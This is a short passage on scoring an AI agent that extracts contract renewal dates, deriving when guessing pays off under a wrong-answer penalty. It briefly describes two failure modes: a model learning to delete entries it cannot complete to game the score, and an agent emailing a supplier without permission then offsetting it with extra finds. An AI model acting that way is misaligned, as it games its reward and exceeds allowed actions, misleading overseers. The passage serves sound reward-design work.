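For training, the size of the penalty determines when a model should guess. If a right answer earns one point, an omission earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). Zhang and colleagues' scoring deducts half a point for an error, so a model should answer whenever that chance is above one-third. With a penalty of four points, the chance would need to be above 80%. The developer can set k by comparing what a wrong date costs the company with what a right one is worth. An unlisted contract must score the same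 as a listed contract with no date, or the model will learn to delete entries it can't complete.

Forbidden actions should be scored separately from this total, because otherwise an agent that emails a supplier without permission could make up for it by finding ten more renewal dates.
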